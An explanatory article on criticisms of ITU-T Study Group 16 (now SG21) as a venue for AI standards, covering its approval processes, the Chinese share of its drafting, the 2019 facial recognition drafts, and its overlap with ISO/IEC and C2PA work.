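# Criticisms of ITU-T Study Group 16 as a venue for AI standards

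## What was Study Group 16, and who now makes its AI standards?

Until the end of 2024, Study Group 16 (SG16) was the multimedia committee of ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union. Critics object to it as a place to write standards for artificial intelligence because, they say, Chinese companies and state bodies dominate the work, it repeats what other standards bodies do, and many of the resulting documents are technically thin. They also say that standards for showing where a picture or video came from cannot stop people who mean to deceive.

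ITU is a United Nations agency with 194 member states. States founded it in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals and brought it into the UN system in 1949 (Alexander, 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*). Companies, technical groups and universities can also join for a fee, and Alexander puts their number at roughly 900. "Sector Members" take part in the technical work alongside governments. "Associates" pay less and have narrower rights, and universities have their own category.

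Every four years, ITU-T's members hold a World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which decides what the study groups will work on. Each study group divides its subject among standing teams called Questions. The teams produce published standards, which ITU-T calls Recommendations. Nobody has to follow a Recommendation unless a law or contract requires it.

### How a proposal becomes a Recommendation

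A document starts as a contribution, a written proposal from a member. If the study group agrees to take up the subject, it opens a work item and names an editor, who is responsible for the draft. Further contributions then change the text, often clause by clause. In April 2024, for example, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology submitted updates to the summary, the introduction and three clauses of a draft on AI, in a contribution that ITU lists under *F.AICP-DA* (2024). Codes like this are working names, and a draft gets a permanent number only near the end of the process.

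Once a draft is mature, the study group puts it through one of two approval processes. The choice determines how much a government has to do to block the text.

Most drafts go through the Alternative Approval Process (AAP), which ITU's *About AAP* describes. The study group first "consents" to the draft, meaning that it considers the text mature enough to go forward. Member States, Sector Members and Associates may then comment during a Last Call, which normally lasts four weeks. If nobody raises anything beyond typing errors, the draft becomes a Recommendation without another meeting.

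If members raise points of substance, the study group's experts try to resolve them, and the chair decides the next step in consultation with ITU-T's secretariat. The chair may open an Additional Review, normally of three weeks, for Member States and Sector Members only, or refer the draft to a full meeting of the study group. That meeting can approve the text, fail to agree on it, or move it to the traditional approval route. If it fails to agree, the chair may consult the parties concerned and restart the Last Call without asking the group for fresh consent. ITU also expects every comment to indicate changes that would make approval easier, so the procedure is somewhat ill-suited to a member that opposes having the document at all.

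ITU-T introduced AAP to save time. The first two standards approved under it, in 2001, were for telephone access networks. Light Reading's *ITU Speeds Standards Process* reported that approval could now come as little as four weeks after notice of the Last Call.

The Traditional Approval Process (TAP) is slower, and governments control it. Its rules are in section 9 of Resolution 1, ITU-T's rules of procedure. The study group "determines" that a draft is mature, and the director of the secretariat then asks all Member States whether the group may consider it for approval at its next meeting. Only Member States may reply. If at least 70 per cent of the replies are favourable, the draft goes to the meeting, where it passes only if no Member State's delegation opposes it. Companies can argue over the wording throughout, but they cannot vote on the draft or veto it. According to the Internet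 Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024), governments left these rules unchanged at their last assembly and postponed any revision until the next one, in 2028.

TAP exists for texts that touch on policy or regulation. Governments have wanted to keep it available even after a draft has started under AAP, the faster process. In a proposal on the AAP rules, the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, a regional body of governments, argued for preserving that flexibility for Recommendations with "policy or regulatory implications" (APT, 2020).

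Study Group 21 (SG21), the committee that inherited SG16's work, most recently met in Geneva from 6 to 17 July 2026, with 509 participants from 35 countries. The meeting's executive summary (ITU, 2026) lists 46 texts consented under AAP and 4 determined under TAP, so 92 per cent of the drafts moving forward took the fast route. The meeting also gave final approval to 4 further Recommendations, opened 63 new work items and dropped 8 existing ones. All 8 came from the two teams that do most of the AI work, which suggests that not every AI proposal survives.

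It is hard to tell from the titles why a draft went through TAP or AAP. One of the 4 TAP texts concerns preserving digital evidence on a distributed ledger (a database that several parties keep jointly), which is clearly of interest to governments. Another covers visual inspection in electricity grids using federated machine learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data. Yet a draft on visual inspection of electrical substations went through AAP at the same meeting.

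None of this makes AAP improper, since engineers have good reason to want a standard for set-top boxes approved without polling 194 governments. But the process favors members who attend and read everything, and it gives the chair real discretion. Both are relevant to the complaint about Chinese dominance.

### From Study Group 16 to Study Group 21

The assembly that met in New Delhi in October 2024 merged SG16 with Study Group 9, the cable television committee, to form SG21. SG21's mandate runs from 2025 to 2028, and its chair is Noah Luo of Huawei.

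The change of number makes little difference to the criticisms, because the AI team remained Question 5 and continued drafts it had begun under SG16. For example, the Chinese ministry's contribution of April 2024 went to Question 5 of SG16 and belonged to a family of drafts with the prefix F.AICP, for "artificial intelligence cloud platform". Question 5 of SG21 was still working on that family in July 2026. The meeting that month approved one of the drafts, on the maintenance of power grid facilities, and abandoned another, on resource management.

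SG21 also inherited SG16's published standards. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the Secretary-General submitted in March 2026, credits SG21 with more than 150 AI-related Recommendations. SG21 had held only two meetings by then, so most of these must be SG16's work. Criticisms of the quality of those documents therefore apply to SG21 too, but criticisms of who runs the committee need to be checked against the new list of officers and editors, who may have changed in the merger.

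The three Questions that matter most here are all in Working Party 3, a sub-committee titled "Media authenticity, processing and AI-enabled applications".

Question 5 handles AI applications. Its July 2026 output included "Framework and Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability", which covers how AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) can work together. Question 5 is the busiest of the three, with 11 of the 46 texts that went through AAP at that meeting.

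Question 6 deals with media coding, the compression of images, sound and video for storage and transmission. It sent forward only one text in July, "Biomedical and general waveform signal coding", but that count is a poor measure of its importance, because it also does ITU-T's share of the work on video compression standards developed jointly with other bodies. It also prepares documents on media authentication.

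Question 7 covers intelligent visual systems, which are in practice mostly cameras with software that interprets what they record. The substation draft mentioned above, "Requirements and framework of substation intelligent visual inspection system", is typical.

Other parts of SG21 also work on AI. The July list includes a voice assistant for vehicles from one team and AI-based checking of online game content from another. SG21 has also set up a Focus Group, a temporary body that prepares material for later standards, on "embodied AI", or AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. At its second meeting, held during the same fortnight, the group had 139 participants from 20 countries and planned 22 documents.

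Critics think three other organisations already do some of this work, and do it better. SC 42 is the joint artificial intelligence committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SC 29 is their joint committee for coding images, audio and video, and includes the JPEG and MPEG groups. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that publishes a specification for signed records of a media file's origin.

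SG21 works closely with SC 29. In July 2026 the two met in Geneva at overlapping times, ran a joint workshop and prepared a joint call for proposals for the next generation of video compression. Their shared expert team will evaluate the proposals in January 2027. SG21 communicates with other committees mainly through liaison statements, which are formal letters that inform or consult. It agreed to send 87 of them after the July meeting.

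### What ITU-T may do on AI

States have given ITU-T a narrower mandate on AI than the number of documents might suggest. It rests on two resolutions, the older of which is ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022), which the Plenipotentiary Conference, ITU's highest decision-making body, adopted in Bucharest. It tells ITU to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) within its mandate and core competencies. It also notes that many other organisations are already writing AI standards and principles, including the joint committee of ISO and IEC to which SC 42 belongs, so governments knew about the overlap when they wrote the mandate.

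The New Delhi assembly added a resolution for ITU-T itself. ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) instructs the study groups to continue "applying AI to telecommunications/ICTs" in their Recommendations, and to review the existing AI Recommendations periodically as the technology changes. It lists suitable subjects, including network operation, energy, security, the Internet of Things, and "services and applications". It does not give ITU-T charge of AI in general, but "ICT" and "services and applications" are broad terms. In July 2026 SG21 advanced two drafts that organise knowledge about homes for household robots to use, and their connection to telecommunications is open to question. The resolution does not define the limits of ICT, so in practice the study group decides what falls within them when it accepts a work item.

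Chinese members acted early to shape how ITU-T would carry out the resolution. In May 2025, China's industry ministry, China Telecom and the equipment maker ZTE submitted a joint proposal to the group that advises ITU-T on its priorities. ITU lists the proposal as *Coordinated implementation of WTSA Resolution 101 on AI technologies* (2025).

The United States, by contrast, proposed to limit ITU's AI work by rewriting the parent text, Resolution 214, at the next Plenipotentiary Conference, in Doha in November 2026. The resolution grew out of proposals that the United States itself made in 2022, as did Canada and European governments, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion post by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski. The new text would have barred ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, and removed the references to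 shared concerns. It would also have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that President Trump had adopted for the US government in a speech to the UN General Assembly that September, according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Rutkowski calls the five other proposals modest. They came from the African, European and Arab regional groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

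The conference ended on 27 November with AI standards among ITU's priorities for the next four years. According to Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, delegates agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", to support international AI standards "for more efficient, resilient" ICTs, and to help developing countries build skills. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes the result as an expansion of ITU's AI work. ITU may do more AI work, but the published wording still ties the standards to communication technology, much as the two resolutions do.

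ITU has not made public whether the American restrictions survived in any form. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's binding record, but that ITU has opened the provisional text only to authorised users. The published priorities mention "AI" but not governance, regulation or ethics. This could reflect a partial American success or a press summary that kept to uncontroversial points. Since SG21 writes technical documents, even a full ban on governance work would probably have left most of its programme intact.

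### What outsiders can read

The Final Acts are not the only documents that ITU restricts. Most contributions and drafts are open only to holders of a TIES account, the login that ITU provides for its members. Anyone can download the published Recommendations, resolutions and summaries of study group meetings for free.

The public can usually see only an index page for a closed document. The page for the Chinese ministry's contribution of April 2024 gives its title, date, source and file size, and the Question that received it, but the text is behind a login. The same is true of the 2025 proposal on carrying out Resolution 101. An outsider can therefore count how many proposals a company or ministry submits and read the final standard. Only members can see what a proposal asked for, who objected and what the editor changed in response, and much of the argument over Chinese influence depends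 on those details.

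## Do Chinese companies and state bodies control its AI work?

At the end of 2019, the Financial Times obtained leaked documents that included some of the closed drafts. They showed Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. The companies included the equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom.

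### The facial recognition drafts

Biometric Update reported in *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* that the facial recognition draft required systems to store people's race, skin colour, "face style", birthmarks, scars and other demographic characteristics in a database. Other proposals covered city and vehicle surveillance.

If cameras from two makers feed one database, the makers need a standard for file formats and for what the fields mean. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* describes the proposals as a way to let different companies' surveillance equipment work together. But a standard can define how to label a field for race without requiring every system to fill it in. Critics complained that the drafts went beyond technical specification into policy, and they seem to have been right about that.

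The companies also had commercial motives. Segal (2019), in *Cyber Week Review*, wrote that they wanted to open markets in the developing world. He noted that the United States had already blacklisted ZTE and Dahua on national security grounds. A source close to ITU told the Financial Times that a proposed standard for smart street lights closely matched the design of a ZTE product.

Human rights campaigners called the proposals a threat to civil liberties, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019). Mehwish Ansari of the human rights organisation Article 19 told the Financial Times that ITU standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present". Ansari also thought the technology was too immature to standardise. Richard Wingfield, head of legal at the rights group Global Partners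 Digital, said that African states tended to go along with what China and the ITU proposed because they lacked the resources to write standards themselves.

Others feared that China would claim a UN "seal of approval" for products that its police had used against the Uighur minority. Axios reported this concern but doubted that a technical committee was the right place to settle it, since the MP3 standard specifies how to encode a song but doesn't control which songs people encode. The comparison is weaker for a draft that listed which personal characteristics to record.

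The draft seems never to have become a standard. In September 2017, China Telecom's *proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems* asked SG16 to start work on facial recognition. The leaked draft is probably the one listed in ITU's public register as *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems*, since the title and dates fit. According to Biometric Update, its sponsors expected to finish it by the end of 2019 and send it through a fast-track approval. Instead, in March 2020 SG16 moved it to the traditional process, in which a single government can block a text, and in April 2021 agreed to stop work on it.

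ITU gives no reason for either decision. The timing suggests that the publicity had an effect, although the members may simply have failed to agree.

SG16 continued to work on surveillance standards after the most controversial draft had gone. It had already published *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019), which covers searching video, detecting events and predicting what will happen next. Its abstract does not mention race or any other personal characteristic. In October 2022 the group put forward *Requirements for intelligent surveillance camera in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2022) for approval. The draft *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018) was still open when SG16 ended. Two of its three editors had also edited the facial recognition text.

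### How much of the work is Chinese?

The most detailed count is in Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study of Chinese influence on standards for emerging technologies. The US Congress had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to commission the study, and the Center for Intelligence Research and Analysis (CIRA), a think tank inside Exovera, carried it out. Exovera belongs to an American defence contractor, so CIRA was hardly neutral, but its ITU figures come largely from ITU's public records.

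CIRA first counted contributions, treating one as Chinese if any Chinese member had sponsored or co-sponsored it. This rule is somewhat generous, since a joint Chinese and Korean proposal counts as Chinese. On this measure, China's share across ITU-T rose from 29 per cent in 2012 to 53 per cent in 2021, while the American share stayed around 10 per cent. In SG16, the Chinese share reached 80 per cent in 2021, the highest in any study group.

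CIRA also checked which organisations had signed up as "supporting members" of 2,766 work items from 2017 to 2022. Chinese organisations supported 65 per cent of the items that named any supporters, but only 36 per cent of all items named any. Eight organisations supported more than 100 items each, and seven of them were Chinese, including Huawei, ZTE, three state-owned operators and the industry ministry.

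The AI figures are smaller but show the same pattern. Between 2017 and 2020, Question 5 of SG16 had five AI work items, more than any other team in ITU-T, and China had proposed all five.

By contrast, CIRA found that 5 of 32 current projects in SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and IEC, had a Chinese editor. It attributes the difference to the fact that ITU-T sets no limit on contributions, editors or supporting members, so a country with many willing participants can keep adding them, while ISO members have to compete for posts. The comparison is imperfect, because ISO publishes much less about who writes its standards. Companies that worry the US government also take part in ISO's work. Exovera reports that all the SC 42 projects with only Chinese editors came from iFlytek, which the United States blacklisted in 2019 over the repression in Xinjiang.

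SG21's report on its July 2026 meeting allows an updated count. ITU lists the editors of all 63 new work items, usually with their employers. Of these items, 46 (73 per cent) have at least one editor who works for a China-based organisation.

| Team | New work items | With a China-based editor | With only China-based editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 5 (AI applications) | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Question 6 (media coding) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
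| Question 7 (intelligent visual systems) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| All other Questions | 41 | 31 | 24 |
| Total | 63 | 46 | 39 |

Three of the lists in the last column end mid-entry, so the true figure could be slightly lower than 39.

A few organisations account for much of this. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, has editors on 23 of the 63 items, including all 8 of the Chinese ones in Question 5. China Telecom has editors on 6 of the 7 in Question 7. Dahua is an editor of two of those, both for video surveillance. One is about running large AI models on the devices themselves, and the other is about AI agents that work together across a surveillance system. China Telecom and Dahua, which were both in the 2019 leak, are still writing surveillance standards.

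The pattern is different in Question 6, where the new items have editors from Dolby, Apple, Intel and the German research institute Fraunhofer, all of which have a large stake in how the world compresses video. Outside Question 6, no American or western European company appears among the editors of the new items. Most of the drafts without a Chinese editor come from South Korea, Turkey and Brazil. Question 5 has two drafts in which China has no part, one on trustworthy media and one on fighting forest fires, and Brazil's telecoms regulator and the University of Brasília are editing both. That is a small change from the years when China proposed all of Question 5's AI work.

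An editor count is a limited measure of control, because editors write up what the group agrees and cannot adopt a text on their own. ITU-T does not cap the number of editors, and each supporting organisation often gets one, so a listed editor may have spent months drafting or done very little. The count also gives the forest fire draft the same weight as a revised conformance specification for H.265, one of the main video compression standards. ITU removes the editors' names when it publishes a Recommendation, which makes it even harder for outsiders to tell whose ideas are in the final text.

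The leadership comes from a wider mix of countries than the editors do. The chair is from Huawei, but none of the 11 vice-chairs is from a Chinese organisation. They come from Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Sweden, Tunisia, Turkey, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uzbekistan. Justin Ridge of Nokia (United States) and Yuan Zhang of China Telecom jointly chair the working party that contains Questions 5, 6 and 7. Zhang is also an editor of 5 of the 7 new drafts in Question 7.

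CIRA had noticed the same pattern across ITU-T. China held about as many study group chairs as other active countries, but it held more of the lower posts, which were plentiful and drew little competition. CIRA could not say which level matters more. The lower level probably matters more for a draft on inspecting electrical substations, which few ministries are likely to read closely.

### Why do Chinese organisations write so much of it?

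Government payments partly explain why Chinese organisations contribute so much. In 2022, Beijing's Chaoyang district offered up to 30,000 yuan, then a little under $5,000, to an organisation that had helped write an international standard. Exovera says Chinese authorities also sometimes encourage members to split their submissions, which raises the count without adding any content. But the payments are capped, and CIRA thought the biggest contributors might continue after reaching the caps. District grants seem unlikely to be the reason Huawei supported 274 work items.

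China's standards administration has also asked its experts to report how many posts they hold in ISO and IEC, how many standards they have led and how many meetings they have attended. A system that rewards such numbers will increase them, whether or not anyone has a plan for the technology. The number of Chinese proposals is therefore weaker evidence of a strategy than it seems.

There is, however, coordination. The Chinese government's 2021 outline for standards policy made AI a priority, the industry ministry submits its own proposals, and the state owns many of the companies involved. Local governments also help. For example, the government of Binjiang district in Hangzhou was due to host the October 2026 meeting of SG21's group on embodied AI. But CIRA describes a confusing mix of departments and overlapping directives, with no single strategy document.

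According to Chinese press reports cited by CIRA, two SG16 Recommendations on data management, from 2018, derived from Chinese domestic standards. Under world trade law, a technical regulation based on a relevant international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. China could in principle have ITU-T publish a standard that Chinese companies had written, then make it compulsory at home with less risk of a challenge from foreign competitors. The worry that the "international" label could protect a home market is reasonable, but for SG16's AI standards it remains hypothetical.

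Western companies mostly stay away and put their effort into industry-led bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's basic protocols. American industry groups told NIST that fees and travel were too expensive for small firms. They also blamed US export controls, whose unclear rules had led some companies to pull out of standards work that involved blacklisted Chinese firms. Those withdrawals left the Chinese firms with less competition.

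No human rights or consumer groups appear among the editors of the 63 new items either. The World Health Organization appears as an editor on a project about protecting eyesight, so outside experts can take on this work. Some rights advocates may have attended the meeting without editing anything, but Article 19's 2019 complaint still looks fair.

According to several of the 2019 reports, developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy once they are published. Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Axios that China offers such countries equipment and funding on condition that they use its standards. If so, the standards spread largely through these deals, and the ITU label makes the deals easier to defend. However, CIRA found little detailed information on which countries had adopted which standards. This gap is serious because the fear of Chinese influence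 abroad depends on adoption.

### Does writing the drafts amount to control?

CIRA pointed out that ITU-T had formally refused only 2 of the 2,766 work items, and concluded that starting more items was "tantamount" to getting more approved. This overstates the link, because a count of formal refusals misses most of the ways a draft can fail. ITU records abandoned drafts separately as "discontinued", and these include the facial recognition draft and the eight items that SG21 dropped in July 2026.

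Chinese proposals can also fail when they face open opposition. In 2019 Huawei and several Chinese partners began to promote "New IP", a redesign of the basic technology of the internet, in ITU-T. The IETF and other critics objected that it ignored existing work and could split the internet into separate networks. In December 2020 Study Group 13, the committee for future networks, voted to reject all work on New IP and banned discussion of it through March 2022, even though Chinese members supplied about half of the committee's contributions at the time of the vote.

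Chinese organisations therefore cannot push a text through against determined opposition, but in much of SG21's AI work they face none. They choose most of the subjects, write the first drafts and supply the people who revise them. They do not control the committee as a whole, and clearly do not control Question 6. They come close to controlling Questions 5 and 7, though other members could end that by taking part.

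Some of this influence is hard to undo. CIRA found that Chinese members often wrote the vocabularies, roadmaps and reference architectures on which later standards build. In 2022, for instance, the only editor of ITU-T's roadmap for AI standards was Chinese. A government may well block a surveillance standard that mentions race, but it is unlikely to send a delegate to Geneva to contest a list of definitions.

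CIRA also reported reasons to doubt that volume brings much influence. Participants in standards work told researchers that Chinese members rarely block other countries' proposals, and that being trusted on a committee can count for more than votes or paperwork. Most of the industry experts whose views CIRA reviewed thought the rules of ISO and IEC were strong enough to stop any one country from dominating, but they excluded ITU-T from that judgment.

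The US government has taken the harsher view. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, listed ITU among the international bodies working on AI governance. It said that Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance had influenced some of these efforts. SG16 had abandoned its facial recognition draft four years earlier, so that part of the criticism was out of date for the group. The criticism about surveillance was fair, and the new drafts from Dahua and China Telecom have strengthened it.

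A company can usually ignore a voluntary standard it dislikes, even if Chinese organisations wrote the whole text. But an African city buying cameras may write the standard into its tender, though the city would have had little say in what the standard requires.

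## Does its AI work duplicate other bodies, and is it technically thin?

Critics say that SG21's AI documents are often too vague to test products against and often overlap with ISO and IEC standards. If a city writes such a document on cameras into a tender, it gains little because it can't test whether a camera complies, and it may find that suppliers elsewhere follow the ISO and IEC standard instead.

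### Question 5 and SC 42

SC 42 and Question 5 officially have different jobs. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), gives it a programme covering all of AI, including basic concepts, data, trustworthiness, governance and testing. SC 42 also advises other ISO and IEC committees that use AI in their fields. Question 5 is titled "AI-enabled multimedia applications". If both kept to these descriptions, SC 42 would write the general standards and Question 5 would work out how they apply to sound and pictures.

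Question 5's work often extends beyond multimedia into general AI. In December 2025, ITU approved F.748.77, on assessing foundation models (large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks). According to ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), F.748.77 specifies a workflow and the dimensions to assess. ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* lists those dimensions as functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and applicability, none of which is specific to multimedia.

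SC 42 had already approved a similar project, ISO/IEC 25059, in October 2020. This "quality model" for AI systems is also a list of characteristics for judging a system. In April 2023 SC 42 added a report on benchmarking such characteristics. F.748.77 is arguably separate, since foundation models were still new when SC 42 planned its quality model. Even so, a multimedia team was an odd choice to write the general version.

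Robustness is one area where the work overlaps. F.748.44, an ITU-T benchmark for foundation models from March 2025, has one sub-clause on it, while SC 42 has a multi-part standard devoted to the robustness of neural networks. One part covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that certain changes to an input cannot disrupt the output, and SC 42 has planned another on statistical methods. SC 42's standard is probably the better starting point for measuring robustness.

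SC 42 and ITU-T also both work on knowledge engineering, which means putting expert knowledge into a form that programs can use. SC 42 began a reference architecture for it in 2020, and in July 2026 Question 5 sent forward requirements for knowledge engineering with foundation models. The ITU-T text is narrower and could build on SC 42's architecture.

The case for dividing work between ITU and SC 42 is stronger for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. ITU's *Requirements and evaluation methods for retrieval augmented generation* (2025) records that ITU approved a Recommendation on it, F.748.52, in March 2025. SC 42's general work on testing applies to any AI system, but there is still a need to specify how to check whether a system found the right document. In July 2026 Question 5 opened a second draft, for systems that handle several kinds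 of media, which fits the Question's title better.

Much of the repeated work on AI agents is inside SG21. ITU's *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2025) divides an agent's abilities into perception and cognition, planning, memory, and execution. In July 2026, Question 5 sent forward its text on how agents can work together, and SG21 opened six more items on agents in five Questions, covering agent infrastructure, two kinds of surveillance system, cars, content delivery and data sharing. Developers can already download working protocols for connecting agents, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, so a list of requirements for interoperability is of limited use to them.

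The clearest duplication involves SC 29 and the compression of AI models. A trained neural network is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and compressing it makes it easier to send to a phone or camera. SC 29's standard for this, ISO/IEC 15938-17, first came out in 2022. ISO/IEC (2026) describe it as a compressed representation of the weights, with a process for decoding them. The standard relies on existing formats to describe the network's structure.

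In March 2025 ITU-T approved its own Recommendation, F.748.53. ITU's *Representation and compression methods of artificial intelligence models* (2025) says the Recommendation offers tools for representing, compressing and packaging models. It therefore has a broader scope than SC 29's standard but includes the same task.

SG16 and the responsible SC 29 team knew about each other's overlapping work. ITU lists a letter from SG16 to the team about the draft and a reply from the team about its own neural network standard, both in late 2023, and a second reply in April 2024. The team wrote again in June 2025, three months after the approval, in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 29/WG4's *LS/i/r on Recommendation ITU-T F.748.53* (2025). Only members can read that letter, so outsiders cannot tell whether SC 29 objected. Both standards went ahead, and SC 29 registered a project for a new edition of its standard in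 July 2026.

### Who does what on authenticity?

Outside ITU, work on showing where media came from is fairly clearly organized around C2PA's specification, which defines the format of signed provenance records and how software should create and check them. ISO has based a standard, ISO 22144, on this specification. JPEG Trust, from the JPEG group in SC 29, builds on C2PA's format and adds a way for users to state what they need to know before they trust a file. A broadcaster and a court could therefore apply different conditions to the same record.

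SG21's role in this is less settled. In January 2025 it set up a temporary group to prepare a new Question on multimedia authenticity. It gave the group until October and asked it to draft terms of reference (ITU, *SG21 ad hoc group on coded multimedia authenticity (AHG-MMA)*, 2025). In July 2026, SG21's list of Questions still did not include one on the subject.

SG21's authenticity work is spread over several teams. In July 2026 Question 6 finished HSTP-MMAuth, "Multimedia authentication framework, workflows and procedures". Question 9, which deals with general multimedia services and the metaverse, was still revising a draft Recommendation called H.MMAuth. Question 5 completed a report on using AI against misinformation and opened its draft on trustworthy media. A company that wanted to follow this work would have to send people to three teams in two working parties.

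None of this yet competes directly with C2PA. HSTP-MMAuth is a technical paper, so it sets no requirements for products. An explanation of how different methods fit into a publisher's workflow could make C2PA's format easier to use. H.MMAuth would be a problem if it defined a second format for the same records, because camera makers and websites would then have to support both or choose one.

### How well do the committees coordinate?

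ITU usually answers the charge of duplication by saying that it talks to the other bodies, but it mostly tells them what it has already decided. Of SG21's 87 liaison statements from July 2026, 12 went to SC 42. ITU marks all 12 "Information", and each announces work that SG21 had just agreed to start. The 13 statements to SC 29 or its teams were also for information.

Eleven of the 87 letters asked for action. Ten of those went to other parts of ITU, and one went to a European committee on blockchain, the only outside body that SG21 asked to do anything. SG21 sent its letter about its finished text on agent interoperability to two other ITU-T study groups and a temporary ITU group, but not to SC 42.

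SC 42 can still answer a letter marked "Information", but it may not have much time. F.748.52 went from registration to approval in less than nine months. SC 42 normally holds two full meetings a year, so it had only one, in October 2024, to discuss the draft. It also had more than 80 liaison partners by then, so a letter about one more ITU-T project could easily go unanswered.

AMAS, a forum that ITU convenes with ISO and IEC, tries to address the problem in authenticity standards. Its members include standards bodies, companies and civil society groups. In July 2025 it published a technical paper that maps existing standards under five headings: provenance; trust and authenticity; identifiers for media files; declarations of rights; and watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in the media. The paper makes it easier to see where projects overlap and where nobody is working.

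AMAS can recommend that committees cooperate or fill a gap, but only each organisation's own members can approve a standard, assign a subject to one committee or make another drop its draft. The AI standards database that ITU runs with ISO and IEC helps people find existing standards but does not stop anyone from writing another. Better information would not have prevented two standards for compressing neural networks, because the committees already knew about each other's work.

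Joint drafting works much better. A single team of experts from ITU-T and ISO/IEC wrote ITU-T's current video compression standard, which is published as both H.266 and ISO/IEC 23090-3. The joint call for its successor took several years to prepare. SG21 also takes part in standards for JPEG AI, which uses neural networks to compress images. ITU's *Executive summary* (2026) lists the conformance tests for JPEG AI under one ITU-T number and one ISO/IEC number, so manufacturers have a single text to follow. Because JPEG AI is AI work, it is hard to argue that ITU-T has nothing to contribute to the field.

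SC 42 has used the same approach with committees inside ISO and IEC. For example, it works on testing AI systems through a joint working group with the software engineering committee, to which each side appoints a convener. The partner committees named in its 2024 list of officers all belong to ISO or IEC. SG21 and SC 42 could set up a joint team for model evaluation, where they overlap most. Until they do, the complaint about duplication in that area is mostly justified.

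### Could anyone build or test a product from the text?

"Technically thin" is a vague charge, so it needs a test. A standard has technical depth if two engineers working independently could use the text to build systems that work together, or if an auditor could use it to pass or fail a product. Some good standards meet only one of these criteria.

H.266 sets out the order and meaning of the bits in a compressed video and the steps a decoder follows to turn them back into pictures. An annex defines profiles and levels, which specify the features a device must support and how much data it must handle. Companies can design their own encoders and compete on how well they compress video, as long as the output follows the standard.

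Two companion Recommendations make H.266 easier to check. One supplies reference software, a working version of the standard that engineers can compare with their own, and the other supplies sample video streams for conformance testing. An auditor runs a stream through a decoder and compares the result with the reference output. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but passing every stream does not prove that the decoder is perfect.

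Question 6 has taken the same approach in newer work. When it finished its waveform coding standard, T.261, in July 2026, it also opened work items for the reference software and conformance specification.

F.748.44, the benchmark for foundation models, instead helps people compare models, so the first half of the test becomes whether two laboratories would get the same result for the same model. ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) sets out the benchmark's clauses. The first five cover preliminaries such as scope, references and definitions. The table below shows the rest and what the laboratories would need from each.

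| Clauses | Subject | Needed for a repeatable result |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2–6.3 | Capabilities and datasets to test | The questions, or an exact rule for choosing them |
| 6.4–6.5 | Testing method and tool | The prompts, model settings and software version |
| 7.1–7.4 | Understanding, generation, reasoning and knowledge | Defined tasks and, for an audit, minimum scores |
| 7.5–7.6 | Reliability and robustness | Specified disturbances and an acceptable loss of performance |
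| 8.1 | Automated evaluation | A scoring formula for each task |
| 8.2 | Manual evaluation | Instructions for the people who mark the answers |

ITU's overview says the benchmark covers types of dataset, such as multiple-choice and subjective questions at different levels of difficulty. Two laboratories could follow that description but choose different questions and rank the same models differently. The clause headings don't show whether the detailed text sets minimum scores, without which an auditor could report a result but not fail a model.

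It is a little unfair to hold this document to the standard of H.266, because a video decoder has one correct output for each stream, while a question to a language model may have many good answers. Publishing a benchmark's questions would also let developers train their models on them, and the scores would soon mean little. But a standard can specify the settings, the scoring and the rules for choosing questions while keeping the questions themselves secret.

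The Recommendation on agents gives formulae for its common indicators in an appendix, but under ITU-T's drafting rules an appendix is not an integral part of a Recommendation. Two companies could therefore calculate an agent's success rate differently and both say they had followed the standard.

ITU says that F.748.52, on retrieval-augmented generation, gives users a better understanding of the technology, helps them set up applications and offers "guidelines" for examining what those applications can do. These are modest aims. The document could be useful to a buyer who has never seen such a system, but it is closer to a buyer's guide than to a specification, and "guidelines" are a weak basis for failing a product.

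Alibaba, Baidu, China Telecom and Huawei signed up as supporting members of F.748.52. This suggests that some large companies want a common checklist, though supporting a draft takes little effort. Use in contracts or product tests would be much better evidence of the checklist's value.

Some of ITU-T's AI work is more precise. ITU's *Technical specification for artificial intelligence cloud platforms* (2024) has separate clauses on the configuration of the computing cluster, the individual machines, the software and the physical environment. It then sets out workloads and metrics. Two laboratories that use the same configuration and workload have a reasonable chance of getting similar results.

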